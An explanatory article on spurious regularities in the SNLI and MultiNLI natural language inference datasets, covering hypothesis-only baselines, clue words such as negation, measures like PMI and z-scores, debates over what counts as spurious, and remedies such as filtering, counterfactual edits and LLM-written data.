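# Spurious regularities in crowd-sourced natural language inference datasets, and whether fine-tuning on challenge data fixes them

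## What is natural language inference, and how were its large datasets made?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The usual version of the task has three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false given the premise, and neutral if the premise does not settle the matter. Researchers have used the task since the 1990s to compare how well computer systems handle meaning, often under its older name, recognising textual entailment.

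*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints a typical set of examples. The premise is "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". The hypothesis "A woman is on the phone" is an entailment. "A woman is walking her dog" is neutral, since the dog may not be hers and she may not be walking it. "A woman is sleeping" is a contradiction.

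The last label depends on knowledge of the world, because no rule of logic or grammar prevents a sleeping woman from talking on the phone. NLI is looser than entailment in formal semantics, where one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every situation where the first is. The guidelines for an early dataset, which Poliak quotes, counted an inference as valid when it was "very probable (but not completely certain)".

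Natural language inference (NLI) appealed to researchers because it requires a system to do little except work out what sentences mean. Translation and dialogue also require a system to produce fluent text, so a poor result may have many causes. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued on these grounds that NLI is a good benchmark for language understanding in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*.

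### How crowd workers wrote the data

The early datasets were far too small to train neural networks. Linguists wrote the FraCaS test suite by hand in the mid-1990s, and it has about 350 examples. The Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, a series of competitions that followed, used datasets with fewer than a thousand examples each.

The labels could also be ambiguous. Suppose one sentence says that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The right label is contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, but neutral if there were two boats. Annotators had no way of knowing which reading to adopt.

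Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, addressed both problems with the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). They took photo captions as premises and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions, one for each label. Because all the captions had to describe the same scene, a worker could usually assume that "a dog" in one sentence was the dog in the other. The guidelines illustrated the task with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

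| Label | What the worker had to write | Example in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A caption that is definitely true of the photo | "There are animals outdoors." |
| Neutral | A caption that might be true of the photo | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." |
| Contradiction | A caption that is definitely false of the photo | "The pets are sitting on a couch." |

Captions describe concrete visible scenes, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility. Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI) to widen the range. They kept SNLI's procedure but took the premises from ten sources: telephone calls, face-to-face conversations, government documents, fundraising letters, the report of the 9/11 Commission, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press, the magazine *Slate*, travel guides, short posts on linguistics,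 and fiction. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 570,152 | about 433,000 |
| Source of premises | Photo captions, nearly all from the Flickr30k collection | Ten kinds of written and spoken English |
| Contributing workers | About 2,500 | 387 |
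| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
| Development and test pairs | 10,000 each | 20,000 each |
| Mean premise length | 14.1 words | 22.3 words |

Both teams then checked a portion of the labels. Four other workers labelled each selected pair, and the pair received a "gold" label if at least three of the five labels, including the writer's, agreed. About 98% of the checked pairs in each corpus received one, and all five labels matched in about 58%. The checking covered the development and test sets, but more than nine in ten of SNLI's training pairs, and all of MultiNLI's, carry only the label the writer intended.

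The SNLI workers agreed least on the neutral label. Their Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the category itself, which groups together unrelated sentences, hypotheses that add detail to the premise, and pairs where only the conventions of conversation block the inference.

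Some pairs have no single right answer. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) discusses a MultiNLI pair with the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it". Of the 100 people who labelled it, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. About 1,500 pairs from SNLI and a similar number from MultiNLI have 100 labels each. Madaan and colleagues found that the majority label differed from the official one in 25% of these SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. These subsets appear to be harder than the full corpora, where the rates are probably lower. Even so, a model that scores around 90% on MultiNLI may have little left to gain, because people also disagree about some of the pairs counted as its errors.

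The worker knew the label before writing the hypothesis, and this matters more than the error rate for what follows. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) compared ten datasets and sorted them by how they were built. In "judged" datasets, people label pairs that a program has put together. In "recast" datasets, a program converts examples from some other language task. In "elicited" datasets, people write a hypothesis to fit a given label. SNLI and MultiNLI were the only elicited datasets in the comparison, and they were also the largest.

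Elicitation is fast and yields equal numbers of each label, but it also means the label can influence workers' choice of words. Their habits left patterns in the hypotheses, which *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) named annotation artefacts. The label checks could not have caught these patterns, because a checker decides only whether one label fits one pair, and a pattern can run across thousands of pairs even when every label is correct.

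### Training, fine-tuning and prompting

A neural model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on an NLI dataset changes the weights in small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the right label for each training pair. Early neural models for SNLI typically started with ready-made representations of single words and had to learn everything else about sentences from the NLI pairs.

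That changed in 2018 with BERT, a Google model trained in two stages (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). In pre-training, the model processed about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and learned to predict a selected 15% of the word pieces from the words on both sides, which required no human labels. In fine-tuning, the researchers continued training it on a much smaller labelled dataset for one task.

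For NLI, BERT receives the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, with a special marker in front. The network turns the marker into a vector C, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two BERT models, which serves as a summary of the pair. A new matrix W, with one row for each of the three labels, converts it into probabilities:

p(label | premise, hypothesis) = softmax(CWᵀ)

The softmax function rescales the three scores so that they are positive and add up to 1. W adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights, but fine-tuning adjusts all 110 million existing weights as well. The larger BERT model reached 86.7% accuracy on MultiNLI, compared with a previous best of 82.1%.

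Researchers who work with challenge sets often fine-tune a model twice. They first fine-tune a pre-trained model on SNLI or MultiNLI, which turns it into an NLI model, and later fine-tune it on a small number of challenge examples. "Fine-tuning on challenge data" refers to the second step.

BERT and its successor RoBERTa are encoders. An encoder represents each word using the words before and after it, and its output feeds a classifier. Most large language models (LLMs) are decoders, which learn to predict the next word from the preceding ones and can therefore write text. Encoders and decoders are hard to compare fairly because developers usually train them on different data and at different sizes. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in what they predicted and whether they could use later words. An encoder with 400 million weights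 outperformed a decoder with a billion on MultiNLI, even after the decoder was trained further in the encoder's style. Encoders are still widely used for classification. Weller and colleagues counted 90 million downloads of the smaller BERT in March 2025.

LLMs make fine-tuning optional, because a user can describe the task in a prompt without changing the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and distinguished two kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contain only an instruction, while few-shot prompts also include some solved examples, typically 10 to 100. They expected prompting to reduce the risk that a model picks up spurious features of a narrow dataset, as it can in fine-tuning, unless those features are common throughout the pre-training text.

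GPT-3 did poorly at NLI, but current models do well. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave several LLMs prompts ending in a choice of answers, such as "Answer with one word: entailment, neutral, or contradiction", and took the most probable answer word as the prediction. On MultiNLI, the open model OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3%, slightly above the 87.8% of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI's training pairs. Other LLMs in the study scored from 67.2% to 88.9%, partly because some of them tended to give one answer whatever the input.

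### What an ordinary test set cannot show

Developers normally judge a model on examples they kept out of training. In both corpora, these examples come from the same collection effort as the training pairs, and a set like this is called the original test set. Testing on it can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not that the model relies on a shortcut that works equally well on both sets.

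*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a small network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to use the shapes' positions instead of their appearance, because position gave the right answer for every training picture.

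*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can reach the correct label, entailment, by working out who paid whom. It can also reach it by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This second rule relies on lexical overlap, the degree to which the hypothesis repeats words of the premise. The two rules give different answers only for a pair such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge", where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it.

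A short calculation shows why a bigger test set would not help. Let f be the valid rule, g the shortcut, and x a sentence pair drawn at random from the collection. The two rules can differ in expected accuracy by no more than the share of pairs on which they give different answers:

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

If workers seldom wrote pairs like the second actor and judge example, the right-hand side is close to zero. Ten times as many test pairs from the same workers would give more precise estimates of both accuracies, but the two accuracies would still be almost equal.

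The remedy is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data collected or built differently from the training data. What it can detect depends on how the data differ. Williams and colleagues reserved five of MultiNLI's ten text sources for the development and test sets, so that models would face unfamiliar kinds of premise. ESIM, a leading neural model of the time, scored 72.3% on the familiar sources and 72.1% on the new ones. This suggests that the model coped with changes of topic and style, but workers had written all the hypotheses under the same procedure, so any habits of theirs would appear in both sets. The same model scored 60.7% on SNLI, compared with 86.7% for an ESIM trained on SNLI. This larger drop is harder to interpret because SNLI's captions differ from MultiNLI's texts in many ways at once.

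A challenge set is an out-of-distribution test designed so that a low score points to a particular fault. It either isolates one phenomenon or uses examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues built a well-known one, HANS, around pairs like those about the actor and the judge. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted a strong model's errors into nine categories and wrote programs that generated test examples for six of them. In one test, which concerns numbers, a premise about 350 pounds of cement entails that there are less than 750 pounds. Another test adds "and true is true" to the end of a hypothesis. This doesn't change the correct label, because joining a sentence to something that is always true doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, and human readers agreed with the original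 label on 91% of a sample. Any fall in a model's accuracy must therefore come from how it handles the extra words.

It is less clear what a failure on a challenge set shows about the model as a whole. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, pointed out that the training data may have given the model no reason to abandon the shortcut, or the model may be unable to learn the phenomenon at all. They proposed fine-tuning the model on a small part of the challenge set and testing it on the rest. On some challenge sets the score then rises steeply, but this does not show whether the model has acquired the missing skill or only a rule that fits the challenge set. The examples for fine-tuning and testing come from the same source, often from the same templates, which are sentence frames with slots for different words. As with the network in the stars and moons example, any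 rule that fits the collection earns a high score.

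## What clues did crowd workers leave in the data, and when is a clue spurious?

### Predicting the label without the premise

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the example hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". It is an entailment if the premise says that two boys are swimming in the pool, a contradiction if it says that two women are, and neutral if it says that two girls are playing basketball. A hypothesis-only classifier should therefore do no better than always choosing the most common label, which would be right about 35% of the time on SNLI and MultiNLI.

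In 2018 three groups independently found that hypothesis-only classifiers do far better. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It predicted the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the test set with familiar text sources and 52.3% on the one with new sources. Tsuchiya reached 63.3% on SNLI with naive Bayes, an even simpler method that uses only word counts:

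ŷ = argmax_y P(y) ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | y)

For each label y, the method multiplies the label's overall frequency P(y) by the frequency of each hypothesis word xᵢ among training hypotheses with that label. It then returns the label with the largest product. Poliak and colleagues used a neural network and reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI's development sets.

More recent encoders get similar scores. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained the compact encoder ELECTRA-Small on SNLI and obtained 61.6% without the premise and 89.4% with it. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, trained BERT on part of SNLI and obtained 72% without the premise. A hypothesis-only score is therefore only a lower bound on how well labels can be predicted from the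 hypotheses, since a different classifier may find clues that the first missed.

Guessing alone gets a third of the labels right, so a score of 67% means that clues determine fewer than two thirds of them. Suppose a share c of the hypotheses contain a decisive clue and the classifier guesses on the rest. Then c + (1 − c)/3 = 0.67, so c is about one half. The same calculation gives about 30% for MultiNLI. These figures are rough because real clues vary in strength.

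Poliak and colleagues ran their classifier on ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table shows accuracy on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where it shows accuracy on the development set drawn from the same sources as the training data.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses come from | Approximate size | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Commonest label |
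|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates about participants in events | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Premises with one word or phrase replaced | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | Programs that generate common-sense statements | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
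| SciTail | School science questions and answers | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Captions altered by rules | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified captions | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Premises with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier's proportional gains over always guessing the most common label were largest on the two datasets where workers wrote the hypotheses. It doubled that baseline score on SNLI and beat it by more than half on MultiNLI, compared with about a third on SPR. This suggests that the clues come partly from the writing task. Tsuchiya drew a similar conclusion from comparing SNLI with SICK. Both describe simple scenes and take many sentences from the same caption collection, but rules produced SICK's sentences, and naive Bayes gained nothing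 on it.

Dataset size complicates both comparisons. The four datasets on which Poliak and colleagues found no gain are also the four smallest, and SICK has 4,500 training pairs, compared with SNLI's 549,367. A classifier may have had too few examples to learn from.

Datasets without worker-written hypotheses can also contain clues. In FN+, replacing a word often produced an ungrammatical sentence, such as "That is the way the system creations", and ungrammatical hypotheses were mostly not entailed. In a sample, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 38% of those it wrongly labelled as entailed. In SPR, many hypotheses state whether something was sentient. A classifier can learn that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is true but lets it label such hypotheses without the premise.

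A low hypothesis-only score is weaker evidence than a high one. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two general-purpose LLMs given only the hypothesis, and 77% to 88% when they also received the premise. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds.) The paper takes this as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. But unless the researchers also trained the LLMs on SEA-NLI's hypotheses, the models had no opportunity to learn regularities peculiar to that dataset, as the 2018 classifiers could with SNLI.

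### Which words and phrases give the label away?

In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for clues by searching the training hypotheses for short phrases that usually occur with one label. The percentages in the examples below show how often a hypothesis containing the phrase has the given label.

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "in this picture" (96%), "A human" (96%) | "There is an" (69%), "are two" (67%) |
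| Neutral | "tall human" (almost 100%), "the first" (89%) | ", said the" (94%), "because he was" (78%) |
| Contradiction | "at home" (94%) | "There are no" (92%), "are never" (90%) |

A classifier that used only such phrases scored 64.4% on SNLI, while fastText scored 67.2% in the same study. On MultiNLI, both scored about 53%. So a list of surface patterns can match most of the accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier.

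The clues suggest that workers often wrote entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one: "dog" became "animal", "guitar" became "instrument" and "beach" became "outdoors". They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and described men and women as people. These changes make a true statement less informative without making it false.

For neutral hypotheses, workers added plausible details that the premise left open, such as an adjective ("tall" or "sad"), a superlative ("favorite"), or a cause or purpose. In an example from Gururangan and colleagues, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and a worker added that she did so to help provide for her family.

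Negation is the best-known clue to contradiction. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" strongly indicate it in both corpora, but workers also wrote contradictions without negation. SNLI's captions mostly describe people doing something, so a worker could contradict nearly any of them by saying that the person was asleep. "Naked" contradicts any description of clothing. "Cat" probably became a clue to contradiction because so many of the photos showed dogs.

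Contradictions seem to contain the most obvious clues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model's confidence averaged 0.84 on contradictions, 0.62 on neutral pairs and 0.58 on entailments. The other labels are still predictable, as Tsuchiya's classifier correctly identified about 68% of SNLI's entailments and 61% of both its neutral pairs and its contradictions.

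Hypothesis length is also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words, while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. This fits the habits above, since adding a purpose makes a sentence longer and removing detail makes it shorter.

Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailments, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with only 0.2% of neutral pairs and contradictions. Because the three labels are equally common, such a pair is an entailment about 96% of the time (8.8 out of 8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2). A hypothesis-only classifier cannot use this clue because it doesn't see the premise. Its scores therefore don't measure reliance on shortcuts based on lexical overlap, including the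 syntactic ones that HANS tests.

An automated search found the same clues. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had an LLM propose surface patterns in MultiNLI as short programs, then tested whether each pattern was associated with a label. The ten patterns they kept included three versions of lexical overlap for entailment, negation and absolute words for contradiction, and hypothesis length for neutral.

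Some of the clues may come from an example in SNLI's guidelines about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment, "There are animals outdoors", replaces the dogs with a more general noun, omits their number and reduces the field to "outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest entailment clues in the corpus. The neutral example adds a purpose clause, with some puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction puts the pets on a couch. In the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak examined, 81% of occurrences of "couch" were in contradictions.

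*Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that such biases generally start with the instructions that dataset creators write. For SNLI, the evidence is that the data resembles the example in the instructions. A firm test would give a second group of workers a different example.

### Measuring the strength of a clue

To rank words as clues, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

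PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Counts published by Román Jaimes allow a worked example. The phrase "is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, and 86% of these occurrences, or about 3,214, are in contradictions. Of the 549,367 training pairs that Tsuchiya counted, 183,187 are contradictions. If each occurrence of the phrase comes from a different hypothesis, then:

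- p(phrase, contradiction) = 3,214 / 549,367 = 0.00585
- p(phrase) = 3,737 / 549,367 = 0.00680
- p(contradiction) = 183,187 / 549,367 = 0.333
- PMI = log [0.00585 / (0.00680 × 0.333)] = log 2.58 ≈ 0.95

"Is sleeping" therefore occurs in contradictions about 2.6 times as often as it would if it were unrelated to the label. A PMI of 0 means no association, and with three equally common labels the maximum is log 3, or about 1.10. "Nobody is" reaches this maximum because all 1,784 of its occurrences are in contradictions.

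A word that occurs only once also has a high PMI with its label, which is a weakness of PMI. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each count to correct for this. A word seen once, in a contradiction, then has a count of 101 for contradiction out of 301, and its PMI is almost zero. The PMI of "is sleeping" falls only from 0.95 to 0.90.

Giving frequency more weight has the opposite drawback of favoring common phrases that are weak clues. Local mutual information multiplies the logarithm by the number of times the word and label occur together. By this measure, the strongest two-word clue to contradiction in SNLI is "in the", although only 42% of its 33,127 occurrences are in contradictions. Román Jaimes multiplied by the logarithm of the frequency instead, which put "nobody is" first and "is sleeping" second. All of these measures rank words, but none determines where in the ranking a word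 stops being a clue.

### Should any single word predict the label?

The strength of a correlation does not show whether it is spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava measured strength by the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when a word is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The odds ratio between "never" and contradiction in MultiNLI is 2.86. The patterns they found in two collections of film reviews, mostly words that express an opinion, had an average odds ratio of about 5. They regard the correlations in the reviews as legitimate because reviewers use such words to express the sentiment being classified.

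Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, reject this exception. In their view, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in a language understanding task, even the one between "amazing" and a positive review. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur after a negation or in a sarcastic remark, and works out the sentiment from the whole sentence. They define a competency problem as one in which no feature predicts the label by itself. For a word xᵢ and three labels, this means:

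p(y | xᵢ) = 1/3 for every label y

They accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting real reviews, but they object to using such data to measure whether a system understands how words combine.

Gardner and colleagues also modelled how human habits cause a dataset to depart from this ideal. Suppose there are two labels, and a certain word is equally common with both. Each time a worker thinks of an example with the word and the second label, the worker discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Among the examples with the word, the share that have the first label becomes:

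(1/2) / [1/2 + (1 − r)/2] = 1 / (2 − r)

If workers discard half of these examples, the share rises from 50% to 67%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the estimate of 67% more precise but doesn't move it back toward 50%. Hiring more workers helps only if their habits differ enough to cancel out, and workers who have read the same guidelines are likely to share some habits.

The model leads to a statistical test. If n is the number of times a word occurs, p̂ the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ the expected share, then:

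z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

If a word occurs 100 times, 60 of them in contradictions, and the expected share is a third, the numerator of z is 0.600 − 0.333 = 0.267, the denominator is √(0.222/100) = 0.047, and z is about 5.7. If the word occurs only 10 times, 6 of them in contradictions, z is about 1.8. PMI without smoothing is the same in both cases.

SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so some would deviate by chance. Gardner and colleagues corrected for this by dividing their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which raises the required z to about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then needs a share of about 57% to count as an artefact. The required share falls to about 41% at 1,000 occurrences and about 36% at 10,000.

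Many SNLI words exceed the threshold, including some that a reader would be unlikely to notice. "For" and "to" have the highest z for neutral, presumably because they introduce purposes, and "there" has the highest z for entailment. PMI ranks these words well below "nobody" because they also occur often with the other labels.

The test can detect a bias that is too small to matter. A share of 36% instead of 33% adds very little to a classifier's accuracy. The number of significant words also depends on the size of the dataset. In a random 24% of SNLI's training data, Gardner and colleagues found far fewer words above the threshold, although the workers' habits were the same.

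### Objections to the single-word criterion

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that the criterion is too weak and that strengthening it would be self-defeating. They illustrate the first point with a sentiment dataset of four texts:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

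Each word occurs once with each sentiment, so the dataset meets the single-word criterion. A model can still memorise the four word pairs. It will then give the wrong answer for "not very good", which contains "very good", and can only guess at "good". To rule this out, a designer would also have to balance pairs of words and, by the same argument, every longer combination. But the meaning of a text lies in its combinations of words, so a model could learn nothing from a dataset in which every combination is equally common with every label.

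Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing all such correlations is desirable. People rely on defaults when a text leaves something unsaid. For example, they assume that someone who receives a gift is probably happy, and that an elephant is probably taller than a zebra. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would understand very little. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend that training data include more contexts that override the defaults, such as negation and sarcasm, and that models be able to abstain. They accept that partial balancing can help models generalise better.

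Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the criterion treats two kinds of correlation alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive review. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls the sentiment counterfactually invariant to "pizza" because changing that word alone never changes the correct label. He considers a correlation most troubling when a word predicts the label even though the label is invariant to it.

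Whether a word predicts the label and whether changing it would change the label are separate questions. If 80% of pizza reviews are positive, "pizza" predicts the label even though changing the word doesn't affect the sentiment. Now suppose that half of positive reviews say "is great" and half say "isn't disappointing", while half of negative reviews say "is disappointing" and half say "isn't great". Then "great" is equally common in both kinds of review and doesn't predict the label, yet replacing it with "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment. Real text is almost never so evenly balanced, so nearly every word predicts the label to some extent. Eisenstein concludes that someone has to use knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful.

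Negation in NLI is a difficult case for his approach. The pair about the bamboo seller has the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The label depends on "not", so it isn't invariant to the word. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates words like "not", which contribute to the right answer but do not determine it, from irrelevant ones like "pizza". The paper argues that neither of the two criteria fits words like "not".

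NLI avoids some of this dispute because its labels describe a relation between premise and hypothesis, so the same hypothesis can be tested with different premises. "Nobody is in the street" contradicts a premise about a crowd there and follows from a premise that the street is empty. "Nobody" matters in both pairs, but its presence is not a valid reason for either label. The same applies to "outdoors", "sleeping" and a long hypothesis, so the clues in SNLI and MultiNLI are spurious even if "amazing" in a film review is not.

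The defence of defaults is weaker here too. A default such as "people who receive gifts are happy" helps a reader infer a hypothesis from a premise, but a rule that sentences about cats are false helps only with sentences written by SNLI's workers.

### Why deleting the easy examples is not enough

Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing the pairs a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, an obvious remedy for these clues, can create new ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "no" occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 850 are contradictions and 150 are neutral or entailments. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", only the other 150 remain, so the word rules out contradiction in the remaining data.

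Deleting pairs that contain clues also removes valid examples of inference. A pair in which "dog" in the premise becomes "animal" in the hypothesis is easy for a hypothesis-only classifier, but it correctly shows that dogs are animals. The problem is that clues are unevenly distributed across labels, not that any single pair is faulty, so Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance clues across labels rather than eliminate them.

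To measure how deletion affects accuracy, Liu, Zheng and colleagues removed SNLI training pairs containing phrases that predicted a label too well, then trained several models, including ESIM, on the remainder. For comparison, they trained the same models on random selections of equal size. The table shows ESIM's accuracy on the full test set and on test pairs whose phrases all point to a wrong label.

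| Training pairs kept | Full test set, clues removed | Full test set, random selection | Misleading pairs, clues removed | Misleading pairs, random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| 67.4% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| 43.8% | 83.8% | 85.9% | 68.8% | 64.2% |
| 19.8% | 78.6% | 83.6% | 63.6% | 62.2% |
| 4.0% | 65.3% | 76.8% | 53.8% | 48.9% |

At every training set size, removing clues gave better results on the misleading pairs than removing pairs at random. But the best improvement over training on all of SNLI was 2.7 points, and stricter filtering soon erased it by leaving too little data. Some of the drop in accuracy on the full test set doesn't mean the model got worse at inference, because models can use clues to score higher on that test set.

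Other filters work without a list of phrases. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that an earlier project had selected because its pairs were ambiguous to a model during training. This subset had far fewer significant words than a random subset of the same size. But a filter that relies on a model removes only what that model can detect. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe a cycle in which designers filter a dataset against current models and larger models soon solve what is left. The best score on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, rose from 47% at release to 93%.

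One can also add new pairs instead of deleting existing ones. Román Jaimes had an LLM edit premises slightly so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" becomes a contradiction once the premise places their trampoline inside. In the resulting collection, the strongest clue phrases occur with their usual label exactly half the time.

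The procedure turns contradictions into entailments and entailments into contradictions, so a phrase that once occurred almost only in contradictions now occurs about equally in both, but hardly ever in neutral pairs. With three labels, the phrase is still a clue, because a hypothesis-only classifier could learn to rule out neutral and would be right half the time on such hypotheses, instead of a third of the time.

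Gardner and colleagues analysed edits of this kind for tasks with two labels. They found that an edited dataset, on its own, is free of single-word clues only if the edits change the label about half the time, whichever words they affect. If every edit reverses the label, a word that survives the edits is as biased as before, but towards the opposite label. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, the label changed 43% of the time for the typical word, and most of the clues disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, the label changed every time, and the edited reviews had as many clues as the originals.

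### Do language models write cleaner data?

LLMs can now write hypotheses faster and more cheaply than crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral some of SNLI's premises and the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each model's hypotheses and on the human hypotheses for the same premises.

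| Author of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only | BERT, hypothesis only | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's labels were at least as accurate as the workers', yet its hypotheses alone almost always revealed the label. Checking labels is no more effective against artefacts in machine-written data than it was in SNLI.

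The LLMs' hypotheses were more repetitive than the workers'. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Naive Bayes exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the LLM datasets using only ten words, whereas on SNLI the ten best words barely improved on always guessing the most common label. One reason may be that SNLI's hypotheses came from thousands of workers with different habits, while each LLM dataset came from a single model.

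Like the crowd workers, the LLMs used general nouns for entailments, intentions and emotions for neutral hypotheses, and negation or an incompatible activity for contradictions. A BERT classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses but only 72% on new ones by the workers. SNLI may have been in the LLMs' training data, but they did not simply copy it. On average, the set of words in an LLM's hypothesis overlapped by only about 20% with that of the human hypothesis for the same premise and label.

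The models did copy from the instructions. The word "there", which opens the guidelines' example of an entailment, was a clue to entailment in both Mistral's and GPT-4's data. "Sitting" and "couch", from the example of a contradiction, were clues to contradiction in Mistral's data. This gives some support to the idea that the same example influenced SNLI's workers, although "there" was a much weaker clue in their hypotheses.

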